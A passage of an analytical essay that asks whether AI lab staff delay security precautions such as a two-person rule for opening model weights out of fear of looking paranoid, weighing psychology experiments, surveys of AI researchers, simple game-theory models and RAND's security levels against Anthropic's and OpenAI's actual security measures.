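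Latané and Darley thought that nobody wants to be the first to "fly off the handle", so each person acts calm while watching how the others react, and mistakes their act for real calm. But people who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they hadn't thought the smoke meant a fire. If they were telling the truth, they had become as calm as they looked, so by the end they were right about one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a group can lose its doubts without discussing them than that its members can keep their doubts and misjudge one another's. Nobody was asked to estimate what the others thought, so the experiment can't show how far people misjudged one another.

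Embarrassment is probably not the whole explanation either. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. Those who believed four other people could also hear it were slower to help than those who thought they were the only one. Because the others could not see how they reacted, they had little reason to worry about looking frightened, but they could assume someone else would help.

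### Company boards

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, studied outside directors, who sit on a company's board but are not executives of the company. These directors are a much closer match to the managers of an AI lab than students in a smoky room are. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the study surveyed outside directors of more than 200 medium-sized American companies. At companies that were doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how far their fellow directors shared their doubts about the strategy. They then raised those doubts less often in meetings, and the board was less likely to change the strategy.

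The magazine gives the example of a Denver charity that was campaigning for legal needle exchanges in the mid-1990s. One outspoken board member wanted to run an exchange illegally. Mary Seawell, the charity's vice president, and the seven other members were all uneasy, but they sat through months of planning meetings without saying so. When Seawell finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her. She had misjudged how many people would disapprove, but the quarrel that followed with the outspoken member was the beginning of the end for the charity.

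Westphal and Bednar found that pluralistic ignorance was worst on boards whose members had different backgrounds and few friendships with each other. This surprised Benoît Monin, a psychologist who also studies the subject, because people usually blame a board's silence on its members being too close. If the finding carries over to labs, researchers who trained together and eat lunch together should know each other's views fairly well. Misjudgements would be more likely between researchers and security staff, or among executives who rarely meet socially.

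Their evidence comes from a survey rather than an experiment. Directors may also keep quiet about a failing strategy because they have no better one to suggest. A struggling company has bad results to prompt a discussion, whereas a lab with weak security may have no incidents on record. But unlike the smoke experiment, the study examined what people thought their colleagues thought.

A study of people at different firms is a better comparison for the version of premise 3 about rival labs. Zhu and Westphal (2011), in *Misperceiving the Beliefs of Others*, proposed that stock-market analysts underestimate how many other analysts share their reservations about companies' plans to buy back their own shares, and so keep reacting favourably to such plans. Executives at rival labs probably also see many of one another's public statements but little of their private doubts.

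### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything people can. In his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he argued that no event short of AGI itself would ever make it socially safe to act on the danger.

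Yudkowsky observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He thought that signs of AGI would always be too debatable to do this. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. When a machine does something impressive, sceptics can reply that the task was easier than it looked, and they were partly right about chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Leading researchers had also said they would be convinced that AGI was near if, for example, they could see how to build it with the tools they already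 had. Yudkowsky argued that by then it would be too late to prepare.

He suggested a test for people who say they are waiting for more evidence. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years but feels too unsure to act, they should imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same odds and agrees on the proper response. If acting now feels very different, their hesitation was not about the date. The engineer could imagine that all her colleagues put the chance of theft at 1% a year and considered her rule a sensible response. If she would then propose it at once, concern about her colleagues' opinions is stopping her, though she may fear losing the argument more than being ridiculed.

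Katja Grace, who has helped run large surveys of AI researchers, replied in 2021. She agreed with about half of the essay but doubted that people escape danger in the way it describes, even in a fire. In Abrams's film, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the smoky room while an alarm was ringing. Grace suggested that when alarms work, it is often because they wake people up or because somebody in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. Alarms also give nervous people something to point to besides their own sense of smell. All of these can help gradually, without a single decisive moment. Grace knew of no such moment behind the precautions that scientists and governments took over the ozone layer and genetic engineering. One reader replied that the rarity of alarms might be the problem, citing the response to covid-19.

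Grace also questioned whether the students in groups were making a mistake, since three people have more information between them than one, and people on their own may be too jumpy. In the original experiment, the students who stayed put were right, because there was no fire. That is a reasonable point about groups in general, but three people can only pool their information if they share it, and most of these students said nothing to the experimenters while the room filled with smoke. Reporting smoke also takes almost no effort, so by Hand's comparison of burden and expected harm, even a small chance of fire would justify it. The objection has more force at a lab, where a precaution may cost millions and colleagues who dismiss it may know something that its supporters don't.

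Another possibility is that people stay in the room because they are afraid of seeming to take charge, not of looking frightened. Someone who walks out of a group implicitly invites the others to follow, and so claims to be worth following. If nobody does, the group has publicly rejected that claim. Grace proposed imagining that you leave with the words "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person". Saying this should make leaving harder if you fear looking frightened, and easier if you fear seeming to take charge. She thought it would make leaving easier.

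If she is right, premise 2 is wrong about why people lose standing. The engineer could find out which fear she has by asking a colleague to sit with her whenever she opens the weights, without suggesting that anyone else do the same. If she is comfortable doing that but not proposing a rule, she probably isn't worried about looking paranoid.

Grace argued that concern normally spreads in small steps. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and says perhaps, and a third gets up to look. People often begin with a joke, which lets them retreat if everyone laughs and go further if somebody takes it seriously. Once one person has left the room, leaving is less embarrassing for the next. The smoke experiment shows that this process can fail among strangers within minutes. People at a lab know one another and have months, so their silence should be less complete than the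 students' and easier to break.

Grace still thought there was somewhat more social pressure against fear than in favour of it. The two therefore disagree less about whether the pressure exists than about whether people can gradually overcome it. Evan Hubinger's public warning about extinction gives each some support, since he spoke without waiting for an alarm and many people reacted badly.

### Measuring the gap

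Miller acknowledges that researchers have usually stumbled on pluralistic ignorance and used it to explain a result after the fact, and have rarely predicted where it would occur. He adds that people, taken together, are usually very good at estimating how common beliefs and actions are, so the cases in psychology journals are exceptions that seemed worth publishing. Without a measurement at a particular lab, the best starting assumption is that its staff know one another's opinions fairly well.

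A survey can also show a gap that doesn't exist if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, average support for the two-person rule is 4 out of 10. A researcher sends everyone a questionnaire about security, and the 200 who reply are mostly people who care about the subject. Their average support is 7, and they correctly estimate that the lab's average is 4. The researcher subtracts 7 from 4 and reports that employees underestimate their colleagues' support by 3 points. The gap appears only because the other 800 employees, whose average support is 3.25, didn't reply.

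The same thing can happen if the two questions are about different people. Safety researchers who say they care more about security than "people in AI" do may be accurately describing everyone outside their own team. A lab could avoid most of these problems by having a whole department vote anonymously on a specific measure and asking each person to guess the result before seeing it.

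## Whether AI researchers misjudge their colleagues' views

Nobody has published a vote like that from a frontier lab. The closest substitutes are a few surveys in which AI researchers gave their own opinions and then guessed how their peers would answer.

### Guesses about a whole field

The largest of these surveys covered natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with each of 32 contested statements, and then to guess what share of the field would agree (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2023). The results below come from the 327 respondents who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues.

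| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| NLP should draw more on other sciences | 53% | 82% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |
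| Building and releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 57% | 59% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |

On average, respondents guessed their peers' views to within two points on AGI, on catastrophe and on easily misused systems, the last being the statement closest to a precaution. If fear of sounding alarmist had kept worried researchers quiet, their peers should have underestimated how many of them there were. The big mistakes were about scientific fashions. Respondents thought nearly half the field believed in scaling, perhaps because the believers were getting most of the attention. These results count against the simple form of premise 3, in which AI researchers generally underestimate how much their peers worry.

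Respondents somewhat underestimated support for regulation, but probably not by enough to silence anyone. Given what the engineer stands to gain and lose, speaking up is worthwhile only if fewer than half of her peers would disapprove. An NLP researcher who wanted regulation would have expected 65% of her peers to oppose it. The true figure was 59%, so in the engineer's position she would have kept quiet even if she had known it.

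The six-point gap may be an artefact of how answers were scored. Respondents chose from five ranges, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its range. Someone who knew that 41% favoured regulation would have ticked 40–60%, which counted as 50%. Gaps of a few points are therefore weak evidence of misjudgement, and the near-perfect matches are partly luck.

Larger gaps are also hard to interpret, because people who have no idea how popular a view is tend to guess near the middle, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. Of the 32 statements, fourteen had the agreement of more than 60% of respondents, and the average guess was too low for all fourteen. Six others had the agreement of fewer than 40%, and the average guess was too high for all six.

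So if 80% of a lab's staff wanted a two-person rule, we should expect staff to underestimate support for it even if nobody was hiding their views. Premise 3 would then be true of the rule, and the engineer might stay silent as a result. But the premise would be equally true of any other popular proposal, such as better software tools, so it could not explain why labs are slow to adopt precautions in particular. That explanation would require staff to underestimate support for precautions by more than they underestimate support for equally popular proposals of other kinds.

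Respondents to the survey underestimated how many colleagues shared a critical view of their field, though the view wasn't about precautions. Two thirds thought most research in their own field was of dubious value, but the average guess was 48%. Just as many agreed that AI models trained on images and other data as well as text could in some sense understand language, and there the average guess was 60%. Politeness may explain the difference, because it is ruder to tell colleagues that most of their work is dubious than to tell them that a model might understand language. Proposing to slow colleagues down could be more like calling their work dubious than like making a general remark about AGI.

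The survey is also old. Michael and colleagues finished it five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many researchers have presumably changed their minds since, about scaling as well as AGI. No one knows how well they now guess one another's opinions. By 2022 they had been arguing about AGI for years, but a rule about who may open a model's weights would have been a new subject for most of them, and people seem to judge opinion on old controversies better than on new ones.

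The respondents also weren't mainly the people premise 3 is about, since 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. They made up about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 58% of them lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If people who care about AGI were more likely to respond, the share of the whole field that considered it a priority would be lower than the survey's 58%, and the average guess of 56% could have been too high.

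### Guesses among specialists

In 2024 a technology company put similar questions to about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. The researchers knew fairly well which lines of research their colleagues found promising. But most did not expect AGI within five years, and they wrongly thought most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making real progress before AGI than they thought their colleagues were.

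These mistakes are the opposite of those in premise 3, because alignment researchers overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were. If they make the same mistake about precautions, a researcher who wants a stricter rule will expect more support than she gets. But alarm is the respectable view among alignment researchers, and they may have assumed that their colleagues held it. The same habit could lead engineers who work on making models more capable to underestimate their colleagues' support for caution.

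The company also surveyed about 250 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They overestimated how promising other members considered work on AI risk. The movement's spending was closer to these guesses than to members' actual views, so respondents may have inferred what others thought from where the money went. An engineer whose lab spends far more on computing than on security could easily infer her colleagues' priorities in the same way.

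The company found its respondents mostly by posting on two online forums. One reader objected that such people would be more junior and less involved than "alignment researcher" suggests. The company replied that about 80% had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection still matters for the respondents' guesses about the community's views, because if they pictured the best-known people in the field when they thought about "the community", they could have been right about those people and wrong only about the others who took the survey.

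On a more unusual subject, specialists in AI research and policy underestimated their colleagues' answers, which is the direction of error that premise 3 predicts. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. They also asked each expert to guess the median answer among experts of the same kind, and participants' pay depended partly on how accurately they guessed. The 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%.

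Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from saying they expect such machines soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. They also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with unusually early expectations. The results for the other groups make the first explanation less convincing:

| Group | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
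| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% |

Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. They seem to have known roughly what a typical expert would answer but had very little idea how their own group differed. The seven forecasters overestimated their peers' answers by about as much as the AI specialists underestimated theirs, and there is no obvious reason social pressure would make forecasters pretend to expect conscious machines. Only two of the 67 participants said they worked in industry, so the survey is at best weak evidence about labs.

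### How worried researchers are

Premise 1 is about what people privately favour. Surveys that asked AI researchers only for their own views appear to give contradictory results on whether researchers are even worried.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad and irreversible. But 77% of the 111 experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, half of 2,778 researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment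 at 5% or more.

The same person could be in all three of these groups. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5% and thinks it will almost certainly flood the internet with false news. Asked for her main worry, she may well write "misinformation", because it is already happening. She would also agree that her profession should be concerned about catastrophe, since 5% is a high chance of such a large loss. If she reads headlines about certain doom, she might also say that people overstate the risk. In Field's survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, assuming everyone answered both.

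Asking researchers for their one main worry shows what comes to mind first, and it makes every worry look rare. Malicious use was the most common answer in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, at 10.6%, but this doesn't show that the other respondents were unconcerned about it. The totals also depend on how finely the survey team sorted the answers. They counted existential risk (3%) separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to as much as 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell under several headings. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", and added that it was about the same in industry as in academia.

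Asking for a probability has the opposite problem, because it raises extinction with people who might never have mentioned it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines that could outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers directly about extinction.

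People's estimates in response to such questions can change with the wording. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Respondents probably found extinction easier to imagine when the question included a cause.

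Survey results depend at least as much on who is asked as on the wording. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, most of whom already thought the danger was serious, gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In Field's survey, safety researchers mostly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Yet people in industry also agreed least that safety work often wastes time, averaging 1.9. They seem to have respected safety work without being very alarmed, but there were fewer than twenty of them, and only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

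A more serious problem for premise 1 is that none of these questions mentions a specific measure and its drawbacks. A researcher who is very worried about AI might still think the two-person rule would do nothing useful, and one who is hardly worried might support it to protect the company's trade secrets. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey does include one result relevant to weights, which is that most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source. Respondents could interpret "open source" as they liked, and most worked at universities. But the result suggests that many AI researchers would sincerely object to locking weights away, and that an engineer who expected this would be right.

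### What lab staff say about one another

The best recent evidence from inside the labs comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), an interview study of 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, covered AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks.

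Those at the labs said that they discussed the risks regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. One was impressed that leaders raised the worries themselves. The subject was more embarrassing in universities, where one PhD student said that anyone who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If frontier labs are this open, their staff should have a fair idea of how worried their colleagues are, and premise 2 is weaker for talk about risk inside a lab than in a university department.

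Talking about a risk is easy, however, and doesn't slow anyone's work. The 25 researchers largely agreed that the risk was serious but split over whether governments or developers should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if an AI crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make the labs more transparent, but only five clearly preferred these to red lines. An engineer could therefore know that all her colleagues are worried and still be unable to guess whether they would support a rule she proposed.

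The researchers also generally reported that their colleagues shared their views. Field et al. had no way to check this second-order belief against what the colleagues thought, and it could be false consensus. Researchers who are comfortable discussing risk are also more likely to accept an interview about it, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

Larger studies include few lab staff. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI risk, but only nine said they worked at a frontier company. In 2026, AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, partnered with Coventry University to open an anonymous survey for staff at six leading developers. The questions cover what discourages people from raising concerns and how their companies handle those concerns, so the survey could be a useful test of premise 2. AIWI has promised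 a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

No published survey has asked frontier-lab employees both what they think of a specific precaution and what they expect their colleagues to think of it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) collected signatures from 1,171 employees, but signatures don't show what the signers expected their colleagues to think, and they leave out employees who were too embarrassed to sign.

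### A survey that could settle it

The necessary study would be small. A lab could describe the two-person rule to every engineer in one department, including what it would cost them, say ten minutes each time they opened the weights. Each engineer would answer four questions anonymously:

1. Should this lab adopt the rule, even if no rival does?
2. What percentage of the department will answer yes to that?
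3. Would you think less of a colleague who proposed it?
4. What percentage of the department will answer yes to *that*?

The condition about rivals in the first question separates people who want the rule from those who want it only if everyone else has to follow it too. The last two questions distinguish opposing a rule from thinking less of the person who proposes it. An engineer might correctly expect 60% of her colleagues to vote against the rule but overestimate how many would think less of her for proposing it, when only 5% would. A survey with questions only about support would miss that error.

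The lab should ask the same four questions about a change that takes as much time but sounds ordinary, such as a slower, more thorough check of new code. The NLP researchers underestimated support for nearly everything popular, so a gap for the two-person rule would mean little without this comparison. If about 60% of the department favoured each change, but the average guess was 50% for the code check and 35% for the two-person rule, the extra 15 points would be good evidence that engineers misjudge opinion about precautions in particular. If the two guesses were the same, premise 3 would not set precautions apart from other changes in that department.

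A survey can show that engineers underestimate support for a rule even if some of them don't answer. Suppose 150 of 200 engineers respond, 60% of them support the rule, and their average guess is that 35% of all 200 do. Even if the 50 who didn't answer all oppose it, 90 of the 200 support it, or 45%, so the respondents have underestimated support by at least ten points. With a response rate of 5%, as in the NLP survey, support could be as low as 3%, well below the average guess.

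Managers should answer separately, and engineers should guess the managers' answers as well as one another's. To find out whether any misjudgement was keeping people quiet, the lab could then show the results to half its teams, chosen at random, and count how many people in each half proposed a new precaution over the next six months.

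## Rival explanations: competition, expense and real disagreement

Even if that survey showed that a lab's engineers badly misjudge one another, the lab might have rejected the two-person rule for other reasons. Its leaders may fear that a rival would get ahead, think that the rule costs too much, or doubt that anyone will steal the weights. According to premise 4, expected disapproval accounts for a real part of the delay that these reasons don't explain.

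### Two games between labs

Let c be what a lab loses to its rivals if it adopts a precaution and they don't. The rule for adopting a measure then becomes

b > k + c + r·q.

If the benefit b stays at 10 and the effort k at 4, but c is 7, then k and c add up to 11. That exceeds the benefit, so the lab holds back even if nobody disapproves (q = 0). Correcting its leaders' beliefs about their peers can't help, because they would lose by adopting the precaution even with everyone's approval.

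The rivals face the same choice. Suppose there are two labs, and whatever one loses by adopting alone goes to the other. These are one lab's payoffs:

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts | 6 | −1 |
| Lab skips | 7 | 0 |

If both adopt, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. A lab that adopts alone gets 10 − 4 − 7 = −1, while its rival avoids the 4 and gains the 7. Each lab is better off by 1 if it skips, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and get 0, although both would prefer 6, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither lab is mistaken about anything, so they would adopt only if something changed the payoffs, such as a law or an enforceable agreement.

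Now suppose that a lab gains only 5 by skipping alone, perhaps because some customers avoid the one company with weak security.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts | 6 | −1 |
| Lab skips | 5 | 0 |

Each lab now prefers to adopt the precaution if the other will and to skip it if the other won't, which makes this an assurance game. A lab that thinks its rival will adopt with probability p expects a payoff of 6p − (1 − p) from adopting and 5p from skipping, so it adopts if p is above one half. Two labs that both want the precaution could both skip it because each thinks the other has a 40% chance of adopting.

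That looks a lot like pluralistic ignorance, but the labs are wrong about what their rivals will do, whereas in premise 3 people are wrong about what their peers would think. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), describes a similar incentive, in which developers may have reason not to invest in security if they believe their peers aren't investing either. Theft makes this worse because someone who wants a frontier model can steal the worst guarded of several similar ones, so one lab's precautions do less good while its rivals have none.

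Expense can keep a lab from adopting a precaution even if the lab has no rivals. The colleague who put the chance of theft at 1% a year valued the two-person rule at $100 million a year, five times its $20 million cost. But much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the lab. If the lab would bear a tenth of it, the rule is worth $10 million a year to the company, half its cost. Leaders who count only the company's losses would reject the rule even if they agreed with the engineer about the danger and didn't care what anyone thought of them.

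These causes can also combine. Suppose c is 5, r (the loss of reputation if every peer disapproved) is 12, and 30% of peers would disapprove. The total is then 4 + 5 + 3.6 = 12.6, and the lab holds back. The total would be 9 without the disapproval and 7.6 without the competition, so the lab would adopt the measure in either case. Its leaders could truthfully blame competition, although embarrassment was just as necessary to the result. Premise 4 therefore requires only that some decisions would have been different without embarrassment, not that embarrassment is the main cause of delay.

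### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Does news of peers' support change behaviour? | Do cheap measures wait as long as costly ones? | Are there private advocates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | Yes | Yes, if they look paranoid | Yes |
| Competition (prisoner's dilemma) | No | No, unless they slow the lab down | Yes, for a rule that binds everyone |
| Competition (assurance game) | Only if it shows that rivals will adopt | No, unless they slow the lab down | Yes, if rivals adopt too |
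| Expense | No | No | Some, until they learn the price |
| Real disagreement | Only if it changes people's view of the risk | No, unless people see almost no risk | Few |

Nearly every explanation allows for some private advocates, so finding them rules out very little. Testing how managers respond to news of peers' support would be more informative, provided that the test separates approval from adoption. A researcher could tell some managers that most staff at rival labs approve of the two-person rule, and tell others that the rivals already have it. Managers who delay out of embarrassment should respond to either message. Managers in an assurance game should respond mostly to news of adoption, and treat approval only as a hint that adoption is coming.

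Real disagreement is hard to separate from embarrassment because the people who think a precaution is pointless are also the ones likely to mock it. Mitch and colleagues recall that in 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist dismissed fears that advanced AI would threaten society as "preposterously ridiculous". An engineer who worked for him and kept quiet about such fears would have been right about what he thought of them. The surveys of AI researchers also suggest that many people in the field sincerely oppose locking weights away.

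### Five levels of security

The protection of model weights is a good case for these tests, because labs have had several years to improve it and there is a common scale for describing how far they have got. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. It then matched protective measures to each of its five levels:

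| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A second person's approval for sensitive access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
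| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, no personal devices nearby, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The engineer's original proposal combines measures from two levels, since a second person's approval belongs to level 3 and machines cut off from the internet belong to level 5. A lab can't make up for one weakness by spending more elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in. Excellent security in a data centre won't stop a thief who can steal a less protected copy of the weights from somebody's laptop.

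RAND warned that level 4 would require sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Level 5 was not yet possible in 2024, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND's experts also largely agreed about what levels 1 and 2 should contain, but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought the measures in level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or a lab's culture were the most controversial. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

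Many of these people worked in security, where caution is respectable, and some remained anonymous, so fear of looking paranoid is a poor explanation for their differences. Real disagreement is therefore a second reason for delay at levels 4 and 5, besides expense. The experts agreed about the lower levels, but experts can agree on what level 2 involves without agreeing that every lab needs it.

### What the labs adopted

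By early 2024, at least one model among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly. RAND thought there had arguably been two such leaks and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Labs lacked some protections that were cheap. According to *Security*, a talk given after RAND's report came out, researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which would keep a lab below level 2. A rule against this costs little, and security specialists consider it so ordinary that nobody would look paranoid for suggesting it. The delay therefore suggests that labs can be slow to adopt measures that are both cheap and respectable. This counts somewhat against the explanation from embarrassment, and convenience is a likelier reason.

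Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under its baseline standard, which included defences against opportunistic theft. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which overlaps with RAND's level 3 but is not the same. The company had not established that the model needed the extra protection, but could not rule out that it did.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to authorise the request, and their permission expires automatically. This is very close to the engineer's two-person rule. Anthropic discussed the control publicly in July 2023 and had it in force within 22 months. A company afraid of rivals laughing at the idea would probably not have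 published it before adopting it.

Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that store a model's weights. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, so a slow connection makes them difficult to steal. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy one terabyte in less than three hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take almost twelve days, which gives the lab much more time to notice.

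Anthropic described many of its new controls as standard practice at other security-conscious organisations. It called the speed limit more experimental and had only a preliminary version running. If embarrassment matters, we should expect labs to finish respectable measures before unusual ones. But unusual measures also take longer to build, and RAND's experts had disagreed heatedly about this one. Some thought limits on output were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and harmful.

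ASL-3 did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. This reason concerns the benefit of the precaution, b, rather than what peers would think.

Eight days before it announced the new protections, Anthropic had also narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it. The company called these employees "sophisticated insiders" and regarded the change as minor. A critic replied online that the exception might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often take over an employee's account, so a lab that can't stop its own staff may not stop criminals either. The critic also suspected from the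 timing that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old wording, but acknowledged that there were innocent explanations and that other companies had made weaker commitments.

Expense or a looming deadline explains this exception better than embarrassment does. Anthropic was about to announce 100 new controls, which a company worried about looking over-cautious would be unlikely to do, and the criticism it received was for doing too little. Strict rules about insiders might still be awkward within a company, because they treat trusted colleagues as possible thieves. If that awkwardness influenced the decision, outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

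### OpenAI after DeepSeek

OpenAI was tightening its security at about the same time. The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the company had installed the fingerprint scanners, restricted access to sensitive information and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. Staff working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues cleared for the project. Futurism called some of these measures "draconian".

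According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, OpenAI had been working on the security changes for months and stepped them up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OODA Loop quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team as saying the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous".

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American agencies later made a similar accusation against China-based AI companies. A distiller doesn't need the weights and can collect outputs by using the model as a customer would. OpenAI's response included fingerprint scanners at the office, which would not prevent this, so it went well beyond addressing the method it said DeepSeek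 had used.

That response has at least three possible explanations. DeepSeek may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that foreign rivals were a serious threat, which would have raised b. It may also have changed the effect of competition. If a rival could copy OpenAI's work, better security would help the company keep its lead, and c would become negative. Finally, the episode may have made the worry respectable. By Aschenbrenner's account, a human resources representative had called it racist, which would have been much harder to say in the spring of 2025. Only the last explanation supports premise 4, and all three would have led to the same security measures.

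Anthropic's announcement is unlikely to have freed OpenAI to act, since OpenAI had started months earlier. The episode therefore gives premise 4 little support. If one lab's public adoption had prompted another to follow within weeks, before any new information about theft, it would have been easier to believe that the second lab had been waiting until it would not be alone.

By late 2026, neither company had moved much further up the scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. Level 3 security is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not a government's skilled hackers.

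Labs thus seem to have stopped roughly where RAND expected sacrifices to grow and experts to disagree more. Expense and real disagreement explain this well. The role of embarrassment is less clear, because the most expensive measures also tend to look the most paranoid. RAND's level 4, for example, includes occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors, which could be unpopular as well as expensive.

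Technical difficulty is a weaker excuse for stopping short of security level 5 than it was in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that developers could build with proven technology to run models, though its limited connectivity and fixed software would make it unsuitable for most uses. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a public standard for level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach that level. Such an effort makes most sense if labs won't pay for level 5 on their own, however much they approve of it.

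### Why other industries have rules

Mitch and colleagues examined seven American systems of security rules, covering industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The body responsible for each system set it up because it believed market forces were not enough to make companies protect themselves adequately.

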